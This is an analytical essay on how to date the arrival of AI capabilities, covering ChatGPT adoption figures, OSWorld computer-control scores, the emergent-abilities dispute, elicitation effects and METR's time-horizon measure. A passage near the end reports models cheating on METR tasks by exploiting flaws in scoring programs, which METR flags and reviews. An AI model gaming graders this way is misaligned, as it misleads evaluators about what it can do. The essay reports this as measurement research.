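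The *New York Times*, citing two people who knew the company's data, reported much lower figures of more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day two months after ChatGPT's release. Willison found these figures more reliable because Similarweb draws on data from browser extensions. Different definitions do not easily explain the gap. Every visitor makes at least one visit, so daily visits should be at least as high as UBS's count of about 13 million different visitors a day, but the *Times* figure is less than half that. Even 30 million users in two months was extraordinary growth, but an analyst's estimate of the jump would be four times as large with one source as with the other.

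The date on which ChatGPT reached 100 million users also depends on how users are counted. UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly visitors in January 2023. It reached 100 million weekly active users about a year after launch, according to the Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*. The consumer plans alone reached 100 million weekly users in early 2024, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, a news article on OpenAI's own research.

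None of these counts gives the exact number of people using ChatGPT. OpenAI has acknowledged double-counting some people who use several devices without logging in, and some who have more than one account. The number of registered accounts is an even looser measure, because it includes people who signed up, asked one question and never came back. The million users reported for the first five days were registered accounts.

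*How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI economists and outside researchers (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 700 million weekly users. The count reached 900 million in February 2026. On 31 July, later than it had hoped, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news report of 29 September, gives the latest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users.

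Two press announcements are too little evidence to show that ChatGPT's growth rate changed, let alone that a new capability caused the change. Taken literally, the announced figures imply that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in the five months to July and 200 million in the next two. But companies announce milestones when it suits them, "more than a billion" may have meant well over a billion, and the July figure may not have been a weekly count.

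### Who uses it for work

A forecast about useful work depends on what people do with the chatbot, and estimates of how much they use it for work differ widely. Chatterji and colleagues found that 27% of use worldwide was for work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, puts the share at 18.5% in a sample of Indian conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts it at 61.1%, compared with 37.3% in global data from OpenAI. The Australian conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs whose contributors may differ from ordinary users, so the contrast with India may have little to do with the countries. These figures are also shares of conversations or messages, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones.

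Surveys can ask workers and firms directly, but the wording of the question can change the answer more than a year of adoption does. Suppose that 10% of workers use a chatbot for their job in a given week, and that these workers are spread at random across firms with ten employees each. A survey that asks workers about the past week finds 10%. If it asks whether they have ever used AI at work, the figure includes everyone who tried it once and gave up. A survey that asks firms whether anyone on the staff used a chatbot that week should find:

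1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

With a hundred employees per firm, the share is almost 100%. But it might be close to zero if the survey question is whether the firm has officially adopted AI, since employees may be using free accounts that their managers don't know about. A manager may also leave out a clerk who drafts emails with AI if the question is about AI "in producing goods or services", or count spam filters if it is about "AI" in general.

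All of these answers describe the same workplaces in the same week. If a survey changed its question from official adoption to any use by staff, it would record an enormous jump even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Customer counts have a similar weakness. 문 reports that OpenAI has more than two million business customers, but a firm counts as one customer whether its staff use the product hourly or never, and adoption inside firms is often slow.

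### Two arrival dates, two results

A forecaster in 2020 could have predicted that public use of language models would rise far above its trend within a fixed period after the models learned to follow instructions. The table shows how that forecast would have done.

| Date counted as arrival | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021, first beta | No mass public use | No mass public use |
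| 27 January 2022, default for developers | No mass public use | 30 to 123 million users |
| 30 November 2022, public release | Already past 30 to 123 million users | About 100 million weekly users |

The forecast fails if the capability's arrival is dated to the beta. If arrival is dated to January 2022, or to the paper that followed in March, the forecast fails with a six-month deadline and passes with a twelve-month one, but only because OpenAI launched a different product, ChatGPT, before the later deadline. An analyst who dated arrival to the paper and checked in the autumn of 2022 would have reported that instruction following had pleased the people rating the answers, left benchmark scores roughly unchanged, and had no effect on public life.

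If the capability's arrival is dated to ChatGPT's release, the forecast passes within weeks. But the number of ChatGPT users, like the number of Xootr scooters, started at zero on the day of release. A fairer measure is the number of people using any language model, including through other companies' software. That number almost certainly jumped too, though by a smaller proportion. It still measures use, however, and people may try a free chatbot out of curiosity without getting much done.

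The later figures make the release look less like a single jump. The weekly user count a year after launch was less than a tenth of the September 2026 count, so most of today's users arrived long after the supposed missing piece did. OpenAI kept improving its models throughout those years, so the November 2022 release cannot account for all of the growth.

ChatGPT's release shows that use can rise abruptly without a comparable rise in measured ability. This supports a missing-piece forecast only if the missing piece can be something like ease of use. A forecaster who named instruction following as the missing piece in 2020 would probably have been right that a popular chatbot needed it, but could not have predicted from the technology when the public would start using one.

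## Computer control: three arrival dates for one capability

Computer control is the ability to operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving a mouse and typing. It is a natural candidate for a missing piece because most office software is meant for people rather than other programs. A model that can write an expenses claim but can't open the expenses system needs a person to submit the claim.

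Unlike instruction following, computer control has a widely used test, so most of its possible arrival dates come with a score. The test is *OSWorld* (2024), from XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. It gives an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text) a Linux computer and one of 369 tasks, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the computer. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model at launch completed 12.24%.

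### From toy web pages to the human score

Researchers taught programs to click and type long before any company sold the ability. In 2017 Shi, Karpathy and colleagues published *World of Bits*, which included a set of toy web pages for training such programs. In May 2023 *From Pixels to UI Actions*, by Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, described Pix2Act, the first model to beat human crowdworkers on a later version of those pages while seeing only screenshots. The 2017 programs could do some of the tasks, so they might count as the first demonstration, but Pix2Act is the more convincing candidate.

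Public availability also has two candidate dates. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta on 22 October. The model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, against 7.8% for the next-best system, and 22.0% when it could take more steps, according to PPC Land's *Claude introduces computer use capability in public beta*. However, the beta was for programmers, who had to supply the computer themselves, as Willison explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024). Three months later OpenAI launched Operator, a research preview that US subscribers to its Pro plan could use through a website. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gives the underlying model's OSWorld score as 38.1%.

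The human score is the obvious choice for the reliability threshold. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the results that XLANG Lab has verified, and three of them could count as the first to pass the human score.

| What counts as arrival | Date | OSWorld score | Months from Anthropic's beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model beats crowdworkers on toy web pages from screenshots | May 2023 | None (no test yet) | 17 before |
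| Developers can use it | 22 October 2024 | 14.9% or 22.0% | 0 |
| Subscribers can use it | 23 January 2025 | 38.1% | 3 after |
| Verified score above the human one, with ten attempts per task | 11 December 2025 | 72.6% | 14 after |
| The same with one attempt | 25 February 2026 | 74.5% | 16 after |
| The same with one attempt and no coding tools | 20 April 2026 | 80.4% | 18 after |

Companies' own announcements add more dates. Another leaderboard, kept by Steel.dev, lists a self-reported 76.26% from TheAGI Company in October 2025. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had surpassed human performance with 75.0%, and AgentWiki's *GPT-5 Computer Use* dates that release to 5 March 2026. The candidate dates for the threshold alone therefore span about six months, and the strictest of them falls almost three years after Pix2Act.

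The scores rose past the human level without a sudden jump. The best verified result was about 61% in the summer of 2025, 69.9% in early October and 72.6% in December. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that could also write code had reached 90.2%.

### Why small errors matter over many steps

Even so, users may experience this steady progress as a sudden arrival, because even a small error rate per step greatly lowers the chance of finishing a long task. As in the invoice example, independent chances multiply, so an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* and can't undo a mistake completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. The table shows the results for three task lengths. Agents take roughly 30 steps on an OSWorld task, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on XLANG Lab's harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

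| Success per step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 74% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 90% | 73% |

Suppose engineers halve the error rate every year, starting from 5% per step. Over four years, success per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, 98.8%, 99.4% and 99.7%. Success on a 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. A firm that needs the agent to succeed at least half the time can't use it until the third year, although the engineers made the same proportional progress every year. Users need different levels of reliability, which is why METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task a model can finish at both 50% and 80% success.

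Real agents depart from the formula in several ways. They can repair mistakes, and an agent with 99% success per step that repairs half its errors would finish a 100-step task 61% of the time instead of 37%. So far they do little of this, and the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent under 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that language models become less accurate as a task goes on, partly because they are more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones.

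Failures also cluster in particular tasks. Each task in *OSWorld 2.0* has about 27 checkpoints, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54.8% of them on average. If it passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would complete fewer than one task in ten million. It completed 20.6% of the tasks, so the formula helps explain why a curve can bend sharply but is not useful for predicting an agent's score.

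### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same calculation is behind a long argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero up to a certain model size and then rose sharply.

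Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit, so a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets a five-digit answer right with probability of roughly *p⁵*. When they instead scored GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved much more smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

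Wei answered that people often care about exact match, since a nearly right sum is still wrong. This is a fair point about usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues explained why the curve bends and gave forecasters a smoother measure to extrapolate, but a customer who needs correct sums will still get results that follow the bent curve.

Later work suggests that scoring can't explain every jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. At some sizes, part of the group learned the task well and the rest failed, with few in between. The share that learned it changed gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. The clearest results come from artificial tasks, so they may not carry over to computer control. If they do, forecasters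 will struggle to tell a typical result from a lucky one, because a company is unlikely to train its largest model dozens of times.

### When only a finished task counts

*OSWorld 2.0* reports both kinds of score, which shows how much the choice between them matters for current agents. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as those in the original test. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 20.6% of tasks complete and a partial score of 54.8%. By August, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% and 77.7%. The completion rate had more than doubled, while the partial score had risen by about two-fifths.

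The right metric depends on what happens to unfinished work. In one task, the agent has to file a travel expenses claim. It must find the correct amount among messy receipts, check it against bank records, respond to an email that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting. If it skips the question and submits the wrong amount, passing most of the checkpoints has little value. But if it stops halfway and a person can see what remains, its work has still saved some time.

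Suppose that every task takes a person 96 minutes and that checking the agent's work takes 20. In some offices, staff can see which parts are wrong and redo only those. In others, mistakes are so hard to locate that staff redo any task that isn't perfect. If the partial score is the share of the work that is usable, the average savings are:

| | Minutes saved with Opus 4.8 | Minutes saved with Opus 5 |
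|---|---|---|
| Staff redo only the faulty parts | 33 | 55 |
| Staff redo the whole task | 0 | 23 |

An office that can correct the agent's work would already find it useful in June and better by August, while an office that has to redo flawed work from scratch would find it useless in June and useful by August. An all-or-nothing metric therefore suits work in which errors do harm before anyone can correct them, or in which finding the errors takes about as long as doing the job.

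Failed attempts also cost money. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed only 13% of tasks but cost about $25 per task, or $196 per completed task. An agent could pass a reliability threshold and still be too expensive to use.

A score can't date a capability's arrival unless its metric is known. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, gives 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but it is unclear whether this is a partial score or a completion rate. A partial score of 72.6% would be slightly below Opus 5's, while a completion rate of 72.6% would be 28 points above Opus 5's and a much bigger advance than any described so far.

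### Elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that people use to bring out what a model can already do. One clear success can show that a model has an ability, but it is hard to justify calling an ability absent after a failure, because the testers may have set the model up badly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, first scored 64.7% on OSWorld, well below the human score. The same model scored 74.0% after OpenAI added a setting that preserves the full resolution of screenshots, according to a note in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Based on the originally published scores, GPT-5.4 improved on the older model by ten points. With the corrected score, the improvement was one point, and the older model could already beat the human score.

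The software around a model, often called a harness, matters just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a verified score of 72.1%, just below the human level, but Steel.dev lists 78.5% for it on Anthropic's revised harness, and it reached 81.5% inside an agent built by Pointer. Step limits have a similar effect: Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The problem also occurs outside computer control. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

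Sometimes a better prompt is enough to reveal a capability. OpenAI asked Operator to find a London concert hall for a particular date, size and price. Operator succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 8 of 10 when the prompt gave exact hours and mentioned the website's filters. OpenAI ran only a few trials to illustrate the product, so the exact rates mean little, but an analyst who used only the vaguer prompt could easily have concluded that Operator couldn't do the task.

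Some changes that raise a score, however, teach the model new skills instead of eliciting ones it already has. XLANG Lab attributes the leading models' success mainly to large amounts of data on how people carry out tasks, and training on that data may teach a model something new. There is no sharp line between teaching and eliciting, but the amount of extra work is a rough guide, since months of training probably add skill and a sharper screenshot doesn't.

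Better elicitation can also move an arrival date earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in one company's agent in December 2025, with one attempt per task, and 76.3% in a university laboratory's agent the following April. The model could therefore have beaten the human score months before anyone showed it. Analysts who report that a capability is missing should state which tools, prompts and budgets they tried, and retest old models when better tools appear.

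### What OSWorld measures

Beating the human score on OSWorld is less impressive than it sounds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task and found most simple. The median task needs six clicks or keyboard actions, and only 5% need more than fifty. The human score came from college students, some of whom were probably using unfamiliar software.

Many of the tasks also require little use of a mouse. An agent can do about 15% of them entirely by typing commands, and can replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. A model can therefore improve its score by getting better at coding. For a forecast about computer control, this is a reason to prefer the April 2026 threshold, which excludes agents with coding tools.

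Some of the checks are faulty. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. In one, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, and the script accepts any reduction in zoom, even to an unreadable 10%. Other scripts are too strict. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 57 OSWorld attempts that the scripts had marked as failures. In eight, the agent had done what the user asked, and in two, the task was broken. If the same share of errors applied to the failures of an agent scoring 72%, its true score would be about 77%. But the study covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often the scripts wrongly marked attempts as successes.

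The comparison with people is also flawed because recent models were tested on a corrected version of the test the students took. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how XLANG Lab dealt with about 300 reported problems in July 2025, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. The lab kept using the human score from the original study. If people would score 80% on the corrected version, the first verified result above them came in April 2026, and if they would score 85%, it came in July. The corrections don't necessarily make the test easier for machines, though. XLANG Lab measured Operator's model at 31.3% on the new version, compared with the 38.1% OpenAI had reported on the old one.

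OSWorld may also have little room left to measure progress. Leading models scored between 78.7% and 85.4% in a comparison published by R&D World (2026) in June, not far below the roughly 90% that a flawless agent might score if a tenth of the tasks are faulty. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scores over 2,800 intermediate goals to get more information from such tasks. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on this version and 83.4% on the original.

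### Reporting an interval

Because so many dates are defensible, analysts should report an arrival as an interval and define both ends. For computer control, the interval might run from May 2023, when a model working from screenshots first beat crowdworkers on toy web pages, to 20 April 2026. On that day XLANG Lab's leaderboard first listed a score above 72.36% for a model without coding tools, with one attempt per task and a limit of 100 steps. Public access began on 22 October 2024 for developers and on 23 January 2025 for some subscribers. Companies may have used the capability internally before then.

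The later end of the range of arrival dates can stay open if the forecaster had harder work in mind. Someone who expected AI to take over office jobs lasting an hour or more might set the threshold at completing half of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks in full. Opus 5 had not reached that threshold in August 2026, and it is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra reached it in September.

The interval shows whether the verdict on a forecast depends on how the capability is defined. Suppose a forecaster predicted that office workers would become much more productive within twelve months of AI learning to control a computer. If the twelve months began with Anthropic's beta, the deadline passed in October 2025, before any verified agent had matched the human score. If they began with the April 2026 threshold, the deadline falls in April 2027. If there was no effect by October 2025, that would refute the forecast only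 if the forecaster had counted a system that fails five times out of six as the missing piece.

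## METR's time horizon: measuring usefulness by the tasks AI completes

An OSWorld score is a percentage on one fixed set of tasks, so it stops being informative once models get close to the maximum. METR instead reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In principle, the same scale covers a model that can look up a fact and one that can do a week's work. It is also closer to what a missing-piece forecast is about, since employers think of work in hours.

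### From timed people to a curve

METR starts by timing people on self-contained tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

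METR then gives the model the same tasks, along with tools and software to manage its work. Researchers first adjust this setup on a small, separate set of tasks. In the real test, the model attempts each task six times, and a program scores most of the results.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

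ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% success the odds are four to one and the log-odds are ln 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β) minutes.

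Suppose that α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. The curve then gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |
| 34 hours 8 minutes | 8% |

The 50% horizon is 2 hours 8 minutes and the 80% horizon is 26 minutes. The calculation doesn't include the model's working time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works alone for two hours.

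### From one hour to 27

METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper, when the best model's horizon was about an hour. In early 2026 it enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and retested some older models. The table gives METR's revised estimates for five models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last row comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

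| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
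| Best public models, on new and harder tasks | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | |

Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The rise from one hour to 27 in twenty months implies 4.2 months per doubling. The two figures can differ because a trend fitted to many models need not pass through the first and last points. Both are much shorter than the seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025. It would take a separate test to establish whether the trend has a break and whether one new capability caused it.

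Changing the task set also changed the measured horizons. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes on the first set and 3 hours 34 minutes on the second, a rise of 55%. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These revisions together shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The tasks changed again in November 2026, so the 27-hour and one-hour horizons are not on exactly the same scale.

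Those figures also apply only to work with checkable answers. The November update included tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But grades like these can't be converted into hours, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

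### The 50% and 80% horizons

When OpenAI released GPT-5, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon was thus more than five times the 80% horizon. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task lengths from how models perform instead of timing people, finds a smaller gap, with the best models' horizons at about two hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%.

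In a missing-piece forecast, a capability's arrival date depends on whether it is dated from the 50% or the 80% horizon. Suppose a firm's jobs take eight hours each, and the firm needs a model that can complete 80% of them. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still holds, a model will meet that threshold when its 50% horizon reaches about 44 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is nearly nine months after the 50% horizon reaches eight hours. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the delay is 17 months. An analyst who dates the capability from the 50% horizon may therefore find no effect on the firm for most of a year, because the firm needs 80%.

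Some employers will need AI to succeed more than 80% of the time. On the example curve above, the 99% horizon is 38 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could determine the result.

Even the 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% one, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so performance on long tasks affects the estimate for short ones. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall without the model getting worse at any task. A METR researcher pointed this out in a METR (2026) note on the method's limitations, adding that the 80% horizon had been something of an afterthought.

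A 50% horizon describes an average across tasks, and on most individual tasks a model either consistently succeeds or consistently fails. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all models and tasks, 83% of repeated attempts gave unanimous results. They would expect about 60% if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve.

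This makes agents more useful than the 50% figure implies, provided that the user can learn which tasks are safe to hand over. It also affects how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them reliably. If attempts were independent and all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a model would need an 84% chance per attempt to succeed four times in a row half the time. On the example curve, tasks would have to be about seven times shorter to reach that rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which they were only about 2.3 times shorter.

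Differences between tasks also complicate the idea that small errors add up over many steps. If an agent had a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but the reported figure is 25. Some analysts took curves of this shape as evidence that an agent's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task, which would be encouraging for very long jobs. Zhao proves that the curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same shape. For five leading models on the first task set, repeated attempts at the same tasks are evidence against a falling risk, although this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. On the second set, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times.

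### How wrong the horizons could be

METR's enlarged task set had only 31 tasks that METR put at eight hours or more. People had been timed on just five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole set rely on an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

This became a serious problem once models could complete most of the tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. Of the 19 software-engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. With so few failures, its time horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

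When models can complete nearly all the tasks in a set, small choices in the analysis also matter more. After METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less, according to a METR (2026) note on modelling assumptions. The software used to run the model adds some variation too. On the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in METR's old testing system and 164 minutes in its new one.

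METR's estimates of how long tasks take people can be too short or too long. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if two people finish a task in two hours and a third gives up after eight, the task counts as two hours long, which is probably too short. But the people METR hires are new to each task, and someone who knew the project might finish in a fraction of the time. METR therefore thinks its task lengths are probably longer than an expert would need in daily work, and compares its participants to new hires or freelancers.

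*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), published on 29 November, tests how these uncertainties affect the results. Counting the failed human attempts raised models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a reported 27 hours could be 12 hours or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

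The trend is much more reliable than the individual figures. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error whose percentage size varies with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, and the public data can't rule this out. Their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and AI progress look slower than it is.

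Task difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in ability would carry a model across this range and appear as a leap in its horizon, which could easily mislead someone looking for a missing piece. However, when Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability directly, the result was almost identical to METR's original chart, so the chart may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

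Cheating is another source of error. A model can sometimes pass without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, which several people then review. It found many cases of cheating when it reviewed GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Undetected cheating inflates a model's time horizon, but counting every detected case as a failure may lower it too much, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Because there are so few long tasks, either error can noticeably change the result.

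### Measures closer to paid work

Even with all these corrections, METR's tasks would not resemble an ordinary job. METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or the need for outside information. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of the 16 and none has more than eight. METR has found that agents do worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks part of it.

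Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 test AI on work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, and results are judged by whether a client would accept them. At launch, the best model matched or beat the professional on just under half of GDPval's tasks, while the best agent completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The benchmarks launched about a month apart, so progress in AI can't explain much of the difference. GDPval gives the model a clear brief and the files it needs for one piece of work, whereas a freelance project requires many kinds of software and a finished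 product with no serious flaw.

More recent evidence from a single employer is closer to the second result. Epoch AI gave its staff's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that falls short of that standard may still save staff time.

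AI companies have also begun to publish how well their agents do on tasks their own employees assign. The most detailed example is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 18 November. Drawing on that post, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model during training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

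Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible because the September one gave no success rate. An agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task meets the standard for a first demonstration, even if it fails at half of three-hour tasks.

### Naam's twelve minutes

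The writer Ramez Naam used these internal figures to criticise forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in messy real work because their designers favour tasks a machine can score. Naam extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, and estimated that the best models on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate of the 80% horizon for tasks inside OpenAI (about twelve minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about nine minutes).

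These ratios partly reflect differences unrelated to messy work. The extrapolated 26.7 hours is for the best model available from any company. When Naam matched the extrapolation to the models the two companies were using, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The extrapolation may also be too high. It is for 80% success, while METR's similar figure of 27 hours is for 50%. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons still applies, METR's best result corresponds to about five hours at 80%, or about 25 times OpenAI's twelve minutes.

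The choice of 80% also matters because some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible, which Naam lists among the objections to the argument. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that has no fix or to find an effect that isn't there. METR removes such tasks when it finds them, but a company's records include them. Suppose that 15% of tasks at every length are impossible and that the example curve describes the rest. The 50% horizon then falls from 128 minutes to 85, and the 80% horizon falls from 26 minutes to five. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

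OpenAI's own numbers suggest that something of this kind may be happening. If an agent completes 80% of twelve-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour ones, a logistic curve through those two points has a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR's 27 hours is twelve times that, a large gap but much smaller than 133 times. The hours aren't equivalent either. An employee who knows the code may need a quarter of the time a newcomer would, in which case a twelve-minute task at OpenAI is a 48-minute task on METR's scale.

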